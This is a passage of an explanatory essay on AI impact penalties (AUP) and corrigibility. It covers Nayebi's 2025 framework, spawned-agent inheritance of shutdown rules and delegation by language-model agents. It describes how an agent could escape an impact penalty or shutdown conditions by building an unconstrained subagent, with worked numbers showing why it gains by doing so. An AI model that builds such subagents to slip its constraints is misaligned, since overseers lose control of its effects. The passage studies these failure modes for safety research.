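In 2023, Naiff and Goel discussed subagents in a short section and accepted Armstrong's conclusions without testing them further. They thought growing power would weaken measures of the state of the world less than it weakens reachability. They also asked whether a restricted system, such as a language model, could get around an impact measure, and whether anyone could prove that it couldn't.

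They suggested training a model on people's ratings of how large an impact various actions have. This could penalise A for building S without anyone defining a subagent, because most people would call the release of a powerful robot that nobody controls a large impact. But the raters would have to recognise S as a powerful agent, which is easy if S is a robot and much harder if it is a corporation or a thousand scattered pieces of code.

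### Making S inherit the constraints

Another response is to restrict what A may build. Nate Soares and colleagues included such a rule in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, their word for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. As Nayebi (2025) paraphrases their conditions in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the system must shut down when asked, must not prevent people from asking, must not try to bring about its own shutdown, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal. Any subagents or successors it builds must also respect shutdown commands.

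Applying this idea to AUP would require S to inherit an impact penalty that measures S's own abilities. Copying the formula word for word isn't enough, because the copy would still measure A's abilities, as it does for Armstrong's S.

In the teleporter world, A would have no reason to build S if S had the same penalty. An Ω high enough to keep A off the glowing squares would keep S off them too. S would take ten turns to assemble and then have to walk 20 squares, so it would press the blue button on turn 30, which is worth 0.04. A would get 0.12 by walking there itself. But A writes S's programme, and an S without the penalty is worth 0.25, so A has no reason to pass the penalty on unless something other than this objective forces it to.

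Nayebi builds the rule into the agent's objective. The agent has five aims in order of priority: to wait for human approval before acting, to keep its off-switch working, to tell the truth, to keep its impact low, and to do its task. Each aim has a weight, from α₁ to α₅, and the gaps between the weights ensure that the agent won't give up safety for success at its task. For the last two aims, the condition is

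α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c|

where B is the largest possible size of the task reward and c is the smallest impact penalty other than zero. If task rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.5, α₄ has to be more than four times α₅. An agent that accepted some impact could then gain at most 2α₅ on its task and would lose more than that in penalties. The designer no longer has to search for a λ at which the agent is both useful and safe, but the proof assumes that the agent can always find a way to act without any impact penalty.

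The low-impact aim uses a variant of AUP:

penalty = (1/k) Σ_i |E_b[u_i(s)] − E_b′[u_i(s)]|

Here b is the agent's belief about the state of the world before acting, b′ is its belief afterwards, and u_1 to u_k are auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. This formula scores the state itself, whereas Turner's measures how much of each reward A could obtain. If u_1 is 1 when the off-switch works and 0 when it doesn't, breaking the switch incurs the same penalty whoever does it. Nayebi's version of AUP is therefore closer to twenty billion questions than to the original, unless the designer chooses auxiliary rewards that measure A's abilities.

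Nayebi also uses a different baseline. The formula assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so it compares the world after each turn with the world before it. Taken literally, it penalises A if S smashes a vase while A is idle, provided that some u_i depends on the vase. That closes the gap in the stepwise baseline. But it also penalises A when a stranger smashes the vase, which gives A a reason to interfere with other people, as the starting-state baseline did.

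### What the proof assumes about spawned agents

In the multi-turn version, creating another agent is a separate action, spawn(θ), where θ is the new agent's code, weights or prompt. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every spawned agent to meet the same shutdown conditions as its parent. The proof meets this requirement by assuming that spawn copies all five aims into the new agent. The theorem bounds the probability that the parent acts without approval, lies or has an impact it should have avoided, but it proves nothing about what the spawned agents do.

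The first difficulty is that the rule covers only agents created through spawn, whereas Armstrong's A assembles S from parts using ordinary movements. To cover this case, a designer would have to recognise when a series of movements amounts to spawning, which again requires a definition of a subagent.

Even perfect copying leaves errors, because the agents have to learn the five aims from data. If each of 1,000 subagents has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Nayebi's limit for the parent also loosens quickly as tasks get longer. It multiplies the learning and planning errors by 1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + …, with one term per turn. At γ = 0.9, this factor is about 17 for ten turns and about 340,000 for a hundred.

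The inherited aims would also make delegation slow. Every subagent would wait for human approval before each action, just as its parent does.

Nayebi considers what happens if someone alters a spawned agent, and proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the conditions. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a certain computer program eventually stops running. A method that always judged such agents correctly would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will stop, and no program can do that. The result concerns agents of unknown origin, so it doesn't prevent a designer from relying on an exact copy. Nayebi also shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, though such a check covers only those steps.

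The paper is theoretical. Nayebi suggests ways to estimate all five aims in current language models, including measuring impact as a distance between a model's internal states. He expects these signals to need much more work before they suit agents that use tools for hours.

### Agents that delegate today

Language-model agents now routinely delegate work to one or more subagents, which often run on the same model as the parent agent. The parent writes instructions for each subagent, starts it, and decides what to do with the result it reports.

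The main difference from Armstrong's case is that the parent usually keeps control. Under a fixed baseline, S escapes a penalty on gains only if it doesn't take orders from A. Present subagents are meant to follow their parent's instructions, and in many systems the parent can stop them or send new instructions. Suppose a subagent gets access to a company's payment system, and the parent can order payments through it. The parent is then better able to reach many goals, so a penalty on gains would apply. The penalty wouldn't apply if the subagent kept the access to itself and took no further orders.

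With AUP's original formula, the parent's control over a subagent also affects the penalty for starting it. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 when a certain report is finished. The parent needs one turn to start a subagent, which then needs four turns to write the report. If the parent idles on turn 1, the report can be ready on turn 6, which is worth 0.531 at γ = 0.9. Now suppose the parent spends turn 1 starting a subagent on a different task that takes eight turns:

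| What the parent can do | Earliest the report can be ready | Value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run several subagents at once | Turn 6 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Run one at a time, and cancel it in one turn | Turn 7 | 0.478 | 0.053 |
| Run one at a time, and only wait for it to finish | Turn 14 | 0.229 | 0.303 |

A parent agent that can start as many subagents as it likes can delegate without penalty, because it would have the same ability if it idled. It then often just waits for the subagent's report. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, waiting incurs no penalty whatever the subagent does, whether or not the parent could have stopped it. An ordinary parent agent would therefore avoid the penalty in this version of AUP without the careful programming that Armstrong's A needed.

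No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an impact penalty on a language-model agent that can delegate. The closest is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which applies a penalty similar in form to AUP's to language-model agents that fix software bugs or play text adventures. None of them hands work to another agent. The penalty compares other models' scores for each proposed action with their scores for a cautious default, so the penalty for delegating would depend on how those models scored the decision to delegate.

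Developers also try to limit side effects through written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. A subagent that runs on the same model as its parent keeps whatever the model learned from such rules in training, much as Nayebi's spawned agents get their parent's aims. But if a user tells the parent to leave a certain folder alone, the subagent may not know about the instruction unless the parent passes it on.
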